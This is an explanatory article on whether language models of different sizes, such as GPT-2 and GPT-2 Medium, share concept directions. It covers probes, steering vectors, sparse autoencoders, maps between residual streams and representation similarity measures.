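# Shared concept representations in language models of different sizes: GPT-2, GPT-2 Medium and beyond

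## Background: layers, activations and concept directions

A language model is a neural network that takes text and assigns a probability to every word, or piece of a word, that could come next. It represents the text internally as long lists of numbers. Many concepts that people recognise in text, such as the positive or negative sentiment of a film review, correspond at least roughly to directions in the space of these lists. Developers often train the same kind of model in several sizes, which differ in the length of the lists and the number of processing steps. Researchers ask whether small and large models have the same directions, and what "same" means in this context. OpenAI's GPT-2 family, from 2019, suits this question well because its four models differ in little besides size.

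### From tokens to a prediction

GPT-2 is a transformer, the network design behind most current language models. A tokenizer first splits the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. An embedding table learned in training then turns each token into a vector. In the smallest GPT-2, this vector has 768 coordinates.

After that, the layers only add to the vector. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe it as a residual stream: a running sum, one for each token, to which every layer adds its output. A layer has two parts, an attention block followed by a feed-forward block (often "MLP"). Writing $h_i^{\ell}$ for the residual stream of token $i$ after layer $\ell$, and leaving out some rescaling steps, one layer computes

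$$u_i^{\ell} = h_i^{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}^{\ell}(h_1^{\ell-1},\dots,h_i^{\ell-1})$$

$$h_i^{\ell} = u_i^{\ell} + \mathrm{MLP}^{\ell}(u_i^{\ell})$$

One token can affect another only through attention. Each attention block has several heads that run in parallel. A head computes a weight for each token up to the current one, uses the weights to mix information from those tokens' residual streams, and adds the result to the current token's stream. Later tokens get no weight because the model has to predict them. The feed-forward block works on each token's vector separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function, and multiplies the result by a second matrix to return it to the original length.

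After the last layer, the unembedding matrix turns the final vector into one score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then converts the logits into probabilities. For example, if a review has called a film incredible and breaks off at "This movie is", a good model gives "great" a higher logit than "terrible".

An activation is the residual stream vector at one token after one layer. The model's width is the number of coordinates in this vector, and its depth is the number of layers.

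### The GPT-2 family

Radford, Wu and colleagues, in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, trained four models:

| Model | Depth (layers) | Width (coordinates) | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (small) | 12 | 768 | 124 million |
| GPT-2 Medium | 24 | 1,024 | 355 million |
| GPT-2 Large | 36 | 1,280 | 774 million |
| GPT-2 XL | 48 | 1,600 | 1,542 million |

The original paper gave the parameter counts of the three smallest models as 117, 345 and 762 million. OpenAI later corrected these figures, but both sets are still in use. The paper also used the name GPT-2 only for the largest model, whereas the name alone now usually means the smallest, as on Hugging Face's *GPT-2* model card.

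All four models learned from WebText, 40 gigabytes of text from about 8 million web pages. Radford and colleagues collected pages that Reddit users had linked to and that had earned at least three "karma" points, and they removed Wikipedia. The models use the same tokenizer, with a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. A sentence therefore becomes the same sequence of tokens in GPT-2 and GPT-2 Medium, so researchers can pair up the two models' activations token by token. The layout of the layers is also the same. Apart from size, the models differ in their learning rates, which the team tuned by hand for each model, and in the random weights from which training began.

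Width and depth both increase with model size in the GPT-2 family, so comparing any two of its models cannot separate the effect of one from the effect of the other. From GPT-2 to GPT-2 Medium, for example, depth doubles and width grows by a third. Researchers often compare layers across these models by relative depth, which is a layer's number divided by the model's number of layers. Layer 6 of GPT-2 and layer 12 of GPT-2 Medium both have a relative depth of 0.5.

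### Finding a direction for sentiment

A concept direction is a vector in the residual stream along which a model represents a concept. In *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023) looked for a sentiment direction in GPT-2 small. They wrote short film reviews from a template, each with an adjective and a verb that were either both positive or both negative. They ran the reviews through the model, recorded the activations at the adjective, and tried five ways of extracting a direction from them.

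The simplest of these is the mean difference. With $P$ the set of positive texts and $N$ the set of negative ones, it is the average activation on the first minus the average on the second:

$$v = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p \in P} h_p \;-\; \frac{1}{|N|}\sum_{n \in N} h_n$$

Another common choice is a probe, a linear function that someone trains to tell the two classes apart. Tigges and colleagues used logistic regression, which estimates the probability that a text is positive as

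$$\Pr(\text{positive} \mid h) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-w \cdot h}}$$

Training adjusts $w$ until these probabilities fit the labels. The direction is $w$ scaled to length one. With either method, a researcher measures the concept in a new activation by taking the dot product of the activation and the direction. A high value means positive sentiment and a low value means negative.

In the first layer of GPT-2 small, the two methods found almost the same direction. The cosine similarity between their directions was 0.991, where 1 means that two vectors point the same way and 0 means that they are perpendicular. A random direction had a similarity of 0.005 with either one. A clustering method that didn't use the labels found a direction with a similarity of 0.83 to the mean difference. This is close agreement in a space of 768 dimensions, where two random directions are nearly always close to perpendicular.

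Film reviews from a template are a narrow test, so Tigges and colleagues also tested ordinary web text. They used GPT-4 to classify the sentiment, in context, of the tokens with the most extreme readings. The mean difference matched GPT-4's labels on 80% of these tokens, and the probe matched them on 89%. Unless that gap is noise, two nearly identical directions can differ somewhat in how well they detect a concept.

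The reading also changes between layers. In a phrase like "You never fail", the word "fail" reads as negative in the first layer and as positive some layers later, once the model has accounted for "never". The reading along the mean difference changed sign between layers 1 and 10 in 89% of 27 negation examples. Comparing two models therefore requires specifying which layers are being compared.

### Reading a concept and steering toward it

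A successful reading shows that an activation contains information about sentiment, but not whether the later layers use it. To find out, researchers have to change the activation and observe the output.

One way is to swap a single component. Tigges and colleagues ran a model on a text and replaced only the part of the activation along the sentiment direction, using the value from a matching text of opposite sentiment. In Pythia-1.4b, a model from the research group EleutherAI, swapping along the mean difference reversed the predicted sentiment in 81.8% of the template reviews but only 17.4% of sentences from real film reviews. Swapping along random directions reversed almost none. A direction optimised specifically for this kind of swap reached 100% and 53.5%, so the mean difference affected the model's behaviour but was far from controlling it completely.

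The other way is steering. Here the researcher adds a multiple of the direction to the activation while the model writes:

$$h \;\leftarrow\; h + \alpha v$$

The vector $v$ is then a steering vector, and $\alpha$ sets its strength. When Tigges and colleagues added increasingly negative multiples of the sentiment direction, the continuations of an enthusiastic review became more negative and stayed mostly coherent. They were still wary of the method, because adding a large multiple can produce activations that no real text would.

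It would be convenient if the best direction for reading were also the best for steering. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, found that it is not. The mean difference $\Delta\mu$ connects the centres of the two classes and ignores how widely the texts within each class scatter. A good detector has to take the scatter into account, because an axis along which positive reviews already differ greatly from one another is a poor guide to sentiment. In the textbook case the best detector is

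$$w \propto \Sigma_W^{-1}\,\Delta\mu$$

where $\Sigma_W$ is the covariance within the classes, a matrix that measures this scatter. The correction tilts $w$ away from the line on which the class averages actually differ.

Sadeghi and Becker built a continuous series of directions between these two extremes and tested them in one model each from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. They adjusted the steering strength so that every direction disturbed the predictions on unrelated text equally. For sentiment and truthfulness, the best direction for steering was closer to the mean difference than the best direction for reading in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept. It was less clear how close the steering direction should be. For sentiment, an in-between direction steered 27 to 56% more strongly than the mean difference, but this advantage shrank or disappeared when the texts for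 reading and steering came from the same source.

### The linear representation hypothesis

All of this rests on the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that neural networks represent the features of their input as directions in activation space. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) counted 11 new papers using the phrase in 2023 and 447 in 2025. The strong version holds that all features are directions, so a single counterexample would refute it. The weak version holds only that some are, which is so easy to satisfy that Lee and colleagues doubt it should be called a hypothesis. They argue that a claim of this kind has a definite meaning only if it specifies the model, the layer, the feature and the data.

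A small GPT trained on records of the board game Othello illustrates why the choice of feature matters. Researchers first used linear probes to look for "black" and "white" pieces in its activations, and these were right only 62 to 75% of the time. Linear probes for "mine" and "yours" reached 99%, which showed that the activations did encode the board linearly.

A space of 768 dimensions has at most 768 mutually perpendicular directions, but far more that are nearly perpendicular. A model can use these to store many features as long as only a few are active at once, which researchers call superposition. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) splits the linear representation hypothesis into two claims, that the model stores features linearly and that a linear function can recover them. Even if both hold, the number of features can grow exponentially with the number of neurons.

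The strong version is nonetheless almost certainly false, as *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) concludes, though many features are close enough to directions for practical purposes. Days of the week are the best-known exception. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) found that in layer 7 of GPT-2 small the days, like the months, lie in calendar order around a circle, which requires two dimensions rather than one. In two larger models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, they intervened on the circle and showed that it helps the model work out which day comes a given number of days after another.

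It is more doubtful that the space between two days on the circle means anything, because the days seem to be seven separate states that happen to be arranged in a ring. In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) moved activations around the circle in equal steps, mainly in Llama-3.1-8B, with checks in Mistral and GPT-2 XL. The model's behaviour hardly changed near each day but changed quickly between days. Mentioning a clock time moved an activation by at most about 6 degrees, while neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart.

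A single sentiment direction describes individual texts less completely than the early results suggested. Du, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Usage-Modulated Sentiment Representations in Large Language Models*, wrote positive and negative versions of the same events in different tones and for different audiences. Averaged over many events, the difference between the positive and negative representations pointed in nearly the same direction whatever the tone or audience, with cosines of 0.953 to 0.975 in Llama, Mistral and Gemma. For a single pair of texts, that common direction accounted for only about 17 to 30% of the squared length of the difference. Part of the rest varied systematically with tone and audience.

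### Sparse autoencoders

The mean difference and the probe both need someone to choose a concept and label texts for it. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs neither. It is a second, smaller network that learns to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. An encoder computes how strongly each dictionary entry is present, and a decoder rebuilds the activation from those strengths:

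$$f = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,h + b_{\text{enc}})$$

$$\hat{h} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f + b_{\text{dec}}$$

Here $\sigma$ is a function such as ReLU, which sets negative values to zero, and $f$ has many more entries than $h$ has coordinates. Training pushes $\hat{h}$ to match $h$ while keeping most entries of $f$ at zero. Each entry is a feature, often interpretable, and its column in $W_{\text{dec}}$ is its direction. The early SAEs in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) used the same vectors for encoding and decoding. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes SAEs with separate matrices, so a feature has one direction for detection and another for reconstruction. Engels and colleagues found their circles by grouping features with similar directions. For a concept named in advance, though, the simpler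 mean difference may work better than an SAE. *AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared methods on 500 concepts for each of several layers in two Gemma models, and the mean difference beat SAE features at both detection and steering.

### Why a direction cannot simply move to another model

A sentiment direction from GPT-2 can't be used directly in GPT-2 Medium. The direction is a list of 768 numbers, while Medium's residual stream has 1,024 coordinates. The coordinates of the two models also don't correspond, so coordinate 5 in one has no relation to coordinate 5 in the other. Adding 256 zeros to the end of the list would therefore correct its length, but the result would point in an arbitrary direction in Medium.

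The reason lies in the architecture. Elhage and colleagues point out that the layers interact with the residual stream only through matrices, so one can rotate the whole stream without changing what the model does. If $R$ is a rotation, replace every activation $h$ by $Rh$, and replace every matrix $W$ that takes the stream as input by $WR^{\top}$. Then

$$(WR^{\top})(Rh) = Wh$$

and each layer receives exactly what it received before. Rotating the outputs that the layers add back completes the change. (The rescaling steps need some extra bookkeeping.) Every coordinate now holds different numbers, yet the predictions are identical, and nothing in the training objective favours one version over the other. Two models of equal width would have the same problem if they started from different random weights.

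In practice, according to Anthropic's *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, some coordinates of trained transformers do stand out from the rest. The paper tentatively attributes this to Adam, the usual training algorithm, which rescales its updates coordinate by coordinate. But this gives no reason for coordinates with the same numbers to stand out in another model. To transfer a direction between models, researchers have to learn the correspondence from data. *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (Chen, Merullo and colleagues, 2025) does this for GPT-2 and GPT-2 Medium with an affine map, which is a matrix multiplication plus a constant offset.

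## What it means for two models to share a direction

Whether GPT-2 and GPT-2 Medium share a sentiment direction depends on what "share" means. Both models may contain the information that a review is positive but encode it differently, use it for different purposes, or compute it in different steps. Most experiments test only one of these possibilities.

### Five levels of sharing

It helps to separate five claims, which run roughly from weak to strong:

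| Level | What has to be true |
|---|---|
| Same information | In each model, a probe trained on that model's own activations can read the concept |
| Same geometry | Texts that lie close together in one model also lie close together in the other |
| Direction carried by a label-free map | A map fitted on ordinary text, without labels for the concept, turns the source model's direction into one that picks out the concept in the target |
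| Same effect when carried | Steering with the carried vector changes the target's output as the target's own vector would |
| Same computation | Both models work out the concept, and use it, by the same steps |

Each claim can be true while the next one is false. For example, suppose two models each represent a text with just two numbers, and take four texts: a positive and a negative review of a film, and a positive and a negative review of a restaurant. Let $s$ be 1 for a positive review and −1 for a negative one, and let $t$ be 1 for a film and −1 for a restaurant. Model A represents each review as $(10s, t)$ and model B as $(s, 10t)$. A probe can read sentiment from the first coordinate of either model, and both hold the same information. But their geometry differs, because A groups the reviews by sentiment and B groups them by subject. In A, the positive film review is 2 units from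 the positive restaurant review and 20 units from the negative film review. In B, these distances are swapped.

A map between two models can fail to carry a direction they share, even when their geometry is identical. Suppose B's activations are a rotated copy of A's, and both models have a direction for Danish text. If a researcher fits the map on English text only, the activations don't vary along the Danish direction, so the regression gives that direction no weight and the map sends it to zero. Chen and colleagues may have met a milder form of this problem when they carried steering vectors for different languages between two Gemma models. The vectors worked well for some languages and barely at all for others, and tended to work better for languages common in web text.

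A transferred direction can also encode a concept in the target model without affecting its output. If B stores sentiment in a coordinate that its later layers ignore, a transferred probe will read sentiment from B correctly, but adding the transferred steering vector won't change B's output. Real models show a partial version of this. In 11 of the 12 transfers that Sadeghi and Becker ran between Llama, Qwen and Gemma, the probe kept more of its performance than the steering vector kept of its effect.

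A vector taken from one model can have the right effect in another even if the two models compute the concept differently. Suppose both models represent "fail" as positive in "You never fail". Model A might apply a general rule that reverses a word's sentiment after a negation, while model B might have memorised common phrases of this kind. The later layers of both models could then use the result in the same way, and steering would work equally well in both. The difference would show only on a phrase that B had not memorised, perhaps "You hardly ever fail".

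A pair of models can fail one level and still meet the next. The two review models have different geometry, but an affine map that divides the first coordinate by 10 and multiplies the second by 10 turns A's activations into B's exactly. Similarly, in two of Sadeghi and Becker's transfers, the sentiment vectors carried into Gemma steered it toward the intended sentiment, although their cosines with Gemma's own mean difference were −0.17 and −0.02.

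Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, ordered formal measures of similarity in this way. They call one criterion stronger than another if every pair of models that passes the first also passes the second. Some criteria can't be ordered like this. Two models can agree on each text's nearest neighbours but disagree on the minimum spanning tree, the shortest network connecting all the texts, or the reverse. So a positive result at one level doesn't necessarily hold at the levels listed above it.

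### Maps between two residual streams

An affine map from model A to model B consists of a matrix $M$ and an offset $b$, chosen so that

$$h_B \approx M h_A + b$$

whenever both models process the same text. From GPT-2 to GPT-2 Medium, $M$ has 1,024 rows and 768 columns, which makes 786,432 numbers to estimate. Researchers run both models on ordinary text, record the activations, and can then find $M$ and $b$ by ridge regression, which minimises

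$$\sum_x \|h_B(x) - M h_A(x) - b\|^2 + \alpha \|M\|_F^2$$

The first term is the squared error of the map's predictions, summed over the texts $x$. The second is $\alpha$ times the sum of the squared entries of $M$. It discourages large entries, which would otherwise let the map fit accidents of the sample. The solution has an exact formula,

$$M = C_{BA}(C_{AA} + \alpha I)^{-1}$$

Here $C_{BA}$ records how each coordinate of B varies with each coordinate of A, and $C_{AA}$ does the same for pairs of coordinates within A. Sadeghi and Becker fitted their maps on 6,400 Wikipedia sentences, each used once in full and once cut to its first half, and chose $\alpha$ using another 3,200 texts.

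The regression is fitted on ordinary text, without labels for sentiment or truth. If a sentiment direction still works after the transfer, the two models must represent sentiment along directions that the fitted map matches up. A weakness of this method is that ordinary text may involve the concept too little. Sadeghi and Becker's maps explained 48 to 70% of the variance in the target's activations on new Wikipedia sentences, but only 13 to 47% on the texts about the concepts themselves. When a transferred direction fails, the cause may therefore be the map rather than the models.

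To go from B back to A, one needs a second map:

$$h_A \approx M_{\text{rev}}\, h_B + b_{\text{rev}}$$

The map from B to A isn't the inverse of the map from A to B, since a matrix between spaces of different dimension has no inverse. Sadeghi and Becker fit the two maps separately. Chen and colleagues train them together by gradient descent, minimising four errors at once: from A to B, from B to A, and for the round trip from each model to the other and back. Minimising the round-trip errors brings the maps closer to undoing each other. However it is trained, though, a linear map from GPT-2 to GPT-2 Medium has outputs that span at most 768 dimensions, so it can't cover at least 256 of Medium's 1,024.

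A Procrustes map is stricter. It may shift and rotate the activations but not stretch them. To find it, one computes the matrix of covariances between the two models' coordinates and factorises it by singular value decomposition into $U S V^\top$, where $U$ and $V$ contain perpendicular directions of length one and $S$ contains only scale factors. Dropping the scale factors gives the map:

$$Q = U V^\top$$

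When $Q$ maps a narrower model to a wider one, it preserves all lengths and angles. An ordinary affine map can stretch one direction, shrink another and tilt two perpendicular directions towards each other. If a Procrustes map reproduces the target's activations well, the target has almost the same geometry as the source. A good fit by an affine map shows only that some linear rule predicts the target's activations from the source's.

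### Steering vectors and probes need different rules

Multiplying a steering vector from model A by $M$ gives the corresponding steering vector in model B. The same multiplication doesn't work for probes, even when one list of numbers serves as both steering vector and probe in model A.

A steering vector is a displacement. If someone moves A's activation from $h_A$ to $h_A + \delta$, the mapped activation in B moves by

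$$\bigl(M(h_A + \delta) + b\bigr) - \bigl(M h_A + b\bigr) = M\delta$$

The offset cancels, so the steering vector for B is $M\delta$.

A probe is a rule for taking a reading. In model A the reading is $w^\top h_A$. Model B supplies $h_B$ instead, so the natural step is to estimate $h_A$ from it with the reverse map and apply the old probe to the estimate:

$$w^\top h_A \approx w^\top (M_{\text{rev}}\, h_B + b_{\text{rev}}) = (M_{\text{rev}}^\top w)^\top h_B + w^\top b_{\text{rev}}$$

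The last term is a constant that shifts all readings equally. The probe for B is therefore $M_{\text{rev}}^\top w$, the transpose of the reverse map applied to the old probe. Chen and colleagues used both rules, which Sadeghi and Becker adopted and call the steering law and the probe law. Similarly, changing units from metres to centimetres multiplies a distance by 100 but divides a price per unit length by 100.

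A small example shows how far apart the two can be. Let model A store two concepts as $(c_1, c_2)$, and let model B store $(c_1 + c_2,\; c_2,\; c_3)$, where $c_3$ is independent of the other two and absent from A. If the averages are zero and there is enough data for the ridge penalty not to matter, regression finds

$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 0 & 1 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad M_{\text{rev}} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

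The bottom row of $M$ is zero because nothing in A helps to predict $c_3$. The last column of $M_{\text{rev}}$ is zero because $c_3$ doesn't help to predict anything in A.

In model A, the vector $(1, 0)$ is both the steering vector for $c_1$ and the probe for it. The steering law turns it into

$$M \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 0 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

Adding this to B's activation gives $(c_1 + 1 + c_2,\; c_2,\; c_3)$, exactly what B would store if $c_1$ were larger by one. The probe law gives

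$$M_{\text{rev}}^\top \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ -1 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

Its reading in B is $(c_1 + c_2) - c_2 = c_1$, as it should be.

For a text with $c_1 = 0$ and $c_2 = 3$, model B stores $(3, 3, c_3)$. The correct probe, $(1, -1, 0)$, gives $3 - 3 = 0$. Carrying the probe forward through $M$ would produce $(1, 0, 0)$, which gives 3 and wrongly indicates that the absent concept is strongly present. The opposite mistake is to steer with $(1, -1, 0)$. This changes B's activation to $(c_1 + c_2 + 1,\; c_2 - 1,\; c_3)$, which raises $c_1$ by two and lowers $c_2$ by one.

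The two laws agree when the map is a pure rotation, because the reverse of a Procrustes map $Q$ is $Q^\top$, whose transpose is $Q$. In the example, they disagree because B mixes $c_2$ into the coordinate that carries $c_1$.

Sadeghi and Becker deliberately carried probes between models with the steering law, which is the wrong law for probes. In Gemma, these probes kept between −10 and 17% of the above-chance performance of Gemma's own probes, which is close to guessing, while the same probes carried by the probe law kept 86 to 91%. In Llama and Qwen, probes carried by the steering law still kept 62 to 87%. The drop was probably larger in Gemma because a direction carried by the steering law tends to detect a concept about as well as the target model's own mean difference does, and in Gemma the mean difference is a bad detector. A random positive review scored higher along it than a random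 negative one only 63% of the time, where 50% is chance, yet adding it to Gemma's activations steered the model's sentiment.

The Procrustes map served as a control because the choice of law doesn't affect it. When fitted on the same Wikipedia sentences, it transferred probes about as well as the probe law in 10 of 12 cases. The collapse in Gemma therefore came from using the wrong law, not from fitting on neutral text.

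### Three measures of similarity

Researchers can summarise how similar two models' activations are with a single number before fitting a map between them. Three such measures are common in research on shared representations. All three use the models' activations on the same $n$ texts or tokens, with one model's activations in the rows of a matrix $X$ and the other's in the rows of $Y$. The two matrices may have different numbers of columns. For the first two measures, researchers also subtract each column's average.

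**Centered kernel alignment (CKA).** Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, proposed to compare relations between texts instead of coordinates. The matrix $XX^\top$ contains the dot product of every pair of texts in the first model, and $YY^\top$ contains the same for the second. Both have $n$ rows and $n$ columns, whatever the models' widths. CKA treats each as one long list of numbers and computes the cosine between the lists, which simplifies to

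$$\mathrm{CKA}(X, Y) = \frac{\|Y^\top X\|_F^2}{\|X^\top X\|_F\, \|Y^\top Y\|_F}$$

The result lies between 0 and 1. Rotating either model's activations or scaling all of them by the same factor doesn't change it, but stretching some directions more than others does.

Kornblith and colleagues wanted a similarity measure that is sensitive to the relative sizes of directions. They observed that networks trained from different random weights develop similar large principal components, the directions along which activations vary most, so the networks appear to share these relative sizes. They also proved that a measure which ignores every invertible linear map becomes useless when the models are at least as wide as the number of inputs. With 500 tokens and GPT-2's 768 coordinates, such a measure would normally give GPT-2 and random noise the same score.

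**Singular vector canonical correlation analysis (SVCCA).** *SVCCA* (Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues, 2017) introduced this older measure, which has two steps. The first keeps only the directions of greatest variance in each model, enough to account for 99% of the total. Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) then finds the pair of directions, one in each model, whose readings correlate as strongly as possible. It repeats the search for further pairs, each uncorrelated with the earlier ones, until the smaller set of directions runs out. The SVCCA score is the average of these correlations. Chen and colleagues used it to choose which layer of GPT-2 Medium to connect with layer 6 of GPT-2.

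Raghu and colleagues described the method as unaffected by affine maps. That is true of the CCA step, but *Hidden Activations are not Enough I* (2026) stresses that it is not true of the whole procedure, because stretching the coordinates can change which directions the 99% cut keeps. The cut is useful because many low-variance directions are mostly noise. In one image classifier, Raghu and colleagues could reduce a layer of 512 neurons to 25 directions with almost no loss of accuracy. However, the cut can also discard a low-variance direction that represents a real concept.

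**Mutual k-nearest neighbours.** For each text $i$, one lists its $k$ nearest neighbours in each model and counts how many names the two lists have in common. With $L_i$ for the list in the first model and $L'_i$ for the list in the second, the score is the average share of names in common:

$$\frac{1}{nk} \sum_{i} |L_i \cap L'_i|$$

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), which made the measure popular, used 10 neighbours among about 1,000 samples, so two unrelated models would score about 0.01. *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) notes that the score for any two models rises to 1 as $k$ approaches the number of samples, so the choice of $k$ matters. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) emphasises that the score does not depend on the order of the neighbours within a list or on their distances. Shi and colleagues show that if one model's distances are a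 distorted version of the other's but keep their order, every list of neighbours stays the same, while CKA can fall, in extreme cases almost to zero.

The four reviews from the start of the section show how much the choice of measure can matter. Model A stores $(10s, t)$ and model B stores $(s, 10t)$:

| Measure | Differences it ignores | Score for the two review models |
|---|---|---|
| CKA | Shifts, rotations, uniform scaling | 0.02 |
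| CCA without the cut | Every invertible affine map | 1 |
| SVCCA | The same, if the cut keeps the same directions | 0 |
| Mutual nearest neighbours, $k = 1$ | Anything that leaves each text's nearest neighbour the same | 0 |

SVCCA gives 0 because it keeps only the top directions that together explain 99% of the variance. Sentiment alone explains just over 99% in A, and subject alone does so in B, so SVCCA compares one direction from each model, and these two are unrelated. An affine map would still carry the sentiment direction from A to B without loss, so low similarity doesn't rule out transfer. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) notes that CKA can also be low for closely matching representations if one of them scales its features unequally, duplicates some or adds redundant ones.

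High similarity doesn't guarantee that two models share a particular concept direction either. Let A store $(10s, t)$ again, and let B store $(10s, u)$, where $u$ is 1 for a long review and −1 for a short one, and length is unrelated to sentiment and subject. CKA is then 0.9999 because the large sentiment direction dominates the score, even though B stores nothing about the subject of the review. All of these measures describe the overall arrangement of the activations, and a concept direction is usually a small part of it.

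Different measures can also give conflicting results. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) corrected several measures for chance agreement between vision and language models. Agreement on neighbours remained after the correction, but the apparent convergence in global measures such as CKA largely disappeared.

### Is a concept one fixed vector?

The transfer laws assume that a concept is a single vector in each model. Hu, Niu and Varma (2026) tested this assumption in *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry* by measuring how context moves a word's representation. They used 23 base models from six families, with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. Base models are trained to predict text but have not been further trained to follow instructions.

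The team chose about 1,000 words and placed each one near the end of six short prompts. A neutral prompt read "Thinking of the following concept:" and then gave the word. The other five directed attention to the word's category, its sensory properties, a typical situation, the feelings it evokes, or general knowledge about it. With $r(w, \tau)$ for the activation at word $w$ in prompt $\tau$, and $\tau_0$ for the neutral prompt, the displacement is

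$$\phi(w, \tau) = r(w, \tau) - r(w, \tau_0)$$

The "evoking feelings" prompt displaced different words in different directions. In the models for which Hu and colleagues report the figures, the leading principal component explained only 7 to 15% of the variance among the displacements. The typical angle between a word's displacement and the average direction works out at 38 to 50 degrees. The displacements still have a sizeable common part, since unrelated directions would be nearly perpendicular to the average. A single vector therefore describes the effect of a context moderately well on average but can be a poor guide to its effect on a particular word. The same was true of sentiment when Du and colleagues varied the tone and audience of their texts.

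Words with many close relatives in meaning tended to move less than words with few, with correlations between −0.22 and −0.32. Concrete words tended to move in directions closer to the average than abstract words did, with correlations between −0.21 and −0.41. These correlations are modest, but they held in all four models that the team examined in detail and at a quarter, half and three quarters of the models' depth.

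Hu and colleagues then asked whether different models move the words in similar ways. As a reference they took Qwen2.5-32B, which had the highest score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across many academic subjects. They compared its displacements with those of the other models in two ways. One was CKA. The other was based on Grassmann distance, which finds the main patterns of movement across the words in each model and measures the angles between the subspaces that these patterns span. Leaving out the older Pythia models, for which there were no MMLU scores, 16 models remained for the comparison:

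| Similarity to Qwen2.5-32B, measured by | Correlation with MMLU score | Correlation with model size |
|---|---|---|
| CKA | 0.779 | 0.314 (not significant) |
| Grassmann distance | 0.808 | 0.665 |

More capable models moved the words more like the reference model did, and capability predicted this similarity better than size. When similarity is measured by Grassmann distance, capability's advantage over size is small for a sample of 16 models. Five of the 16 also belong to the same Qwen2.5 family as the reference. Hu and colleagues add that better models may have had better training data, which could produce the same correlation. The result is a reason not to treat parameter count as the only thing that could make GPT-2 and GPT-2 Medium alike.

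A prediction test gave more direct evidence that models share the pattern. The team set aside a fifth of the words and predicted how context would move them in a target model B, using a source model A only to decide which other words were relevant:

$$\hat\phi_B(w) = \frac{\sum_j s_A(w, w_j)\, \phi_B(w_j)}{\sum_j |s_A(w, w_j)|}$$

Here $s_A(w, w_j)$ is the cosine similarity between the displacements of the two words in A, and the sum runs over the words the team had not set aside. In effect, the formula assumes that if context moves "river" much as it moves "lake" in A, it does the same in B. With Qwen2.5-7B as the source and a Llama, a Ministral and a Gemma model as targets, the predictions ranked the sizes of the displacements better than chance. They also captured part of each word's own direction of movement after the researchers had subtracted the average. Predictions with shuffled similarities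 scored close to zero on both measures.

These tests concern shared geometry. They did not map a direction from one model to another, since the formula builds each prediction from displacements measured in the target model, and nobody used the result to steer a model. Hu and colleagues checked that the agreement between models goes beyond which words tend to occur together. For a smaller set of about 300 words, two language models resembled each other more than either resembled Word2Vec or GloVe, older methods that give each word one fixed vector. Scrambling which words went with which prompts also lowered the similarity.

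The mean difference and the steering vectors built from it average movements of this kind over many texts. These averages can match closely between two models even when the movements for individual texts differ. Whether a direction carried from one model to the other appears to work may therefore depend on which texts researchers used to compute it and which they used to test it.

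## Why separately trained models might share directions

OpenAI trained GPT-2 and GPT-2 Medium separately, from different random weights. If they still share a sentiment direction, three arguments might explain why. The first is the mathematical argument that a model's predictions may largely determine its final representation. The second is that models trained on the same text might all use a common set of features. The third, which is more ambitious, is that capable models converge on a shared model of the world. Each argument has a weak premise. A simpler alternative to all three is that the two models learned from the same text with the same tokenizer.

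### Equal predictions imply a linear map

Write $f(x)$ for the vector that enters GPT-2's unembedding matrix after a context $x$, and $g(y)$ for the row of that matrix belonging to token $y$. The logit of $y$ is the dot product of the two, so

$$p(y \mid x) = \frac{e^{f(x)\cdot g(y)}}{\sum_{y'} e^{f(x)\cdot g(y')}}$$

Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, proved that the predictions of such a model fix $f$ up to a linear map. Their theorem has four premises:

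1. Both models compute their probabilities by this formula.
2. The vector $f(x)$ has the same number of coordinates, $d$, in both models.
3. There are $d$ pairs of tokens $(a, b)$ for which the differences $g(a) - g(b)$ are linearly independent in each model. This is the diversity condition.
4. The two models give every token the same probability in every context.

It follows that $f_2(x) = A f_1(x)$ for every context, with a single invertible matrix $A$.

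The proof is short. If two models agree on the probabilities of tokens $a$ and $b$, they also agree on the ratio of these probabilities. The sum in the denominator cancels out of the ratio, and taking logarithms leaves

$$(g_1(a) - g_1(b)) \cdot f_1(x) = (g_2(a) - g_2(b)) \cdot f_2(x)$$

Each pair of tokens gives one such equation. Collect $d$ pairs and put their differences into the columns of two matrices, $L_1$ and $L_2$. Then

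$$L_1^\top f_1(x) = L_2^\top f_2(x)$$

By the diversity condition both matrices have inverses, so $A = (L_2^\top)^{-1} L_1^\top$, which doesn't depend on the context.

The diversity requirement is mild for GPT-2, because a width of 768 needs at least 769 tokens and the vocabulary has 50,257. If the conclusion holds, the probe law converts any probe on one model's final vectors into a probe on the other's without error. The same concepts are therefore linearly readable from both models' final vectors, though the geometry of those vectors can still differ.

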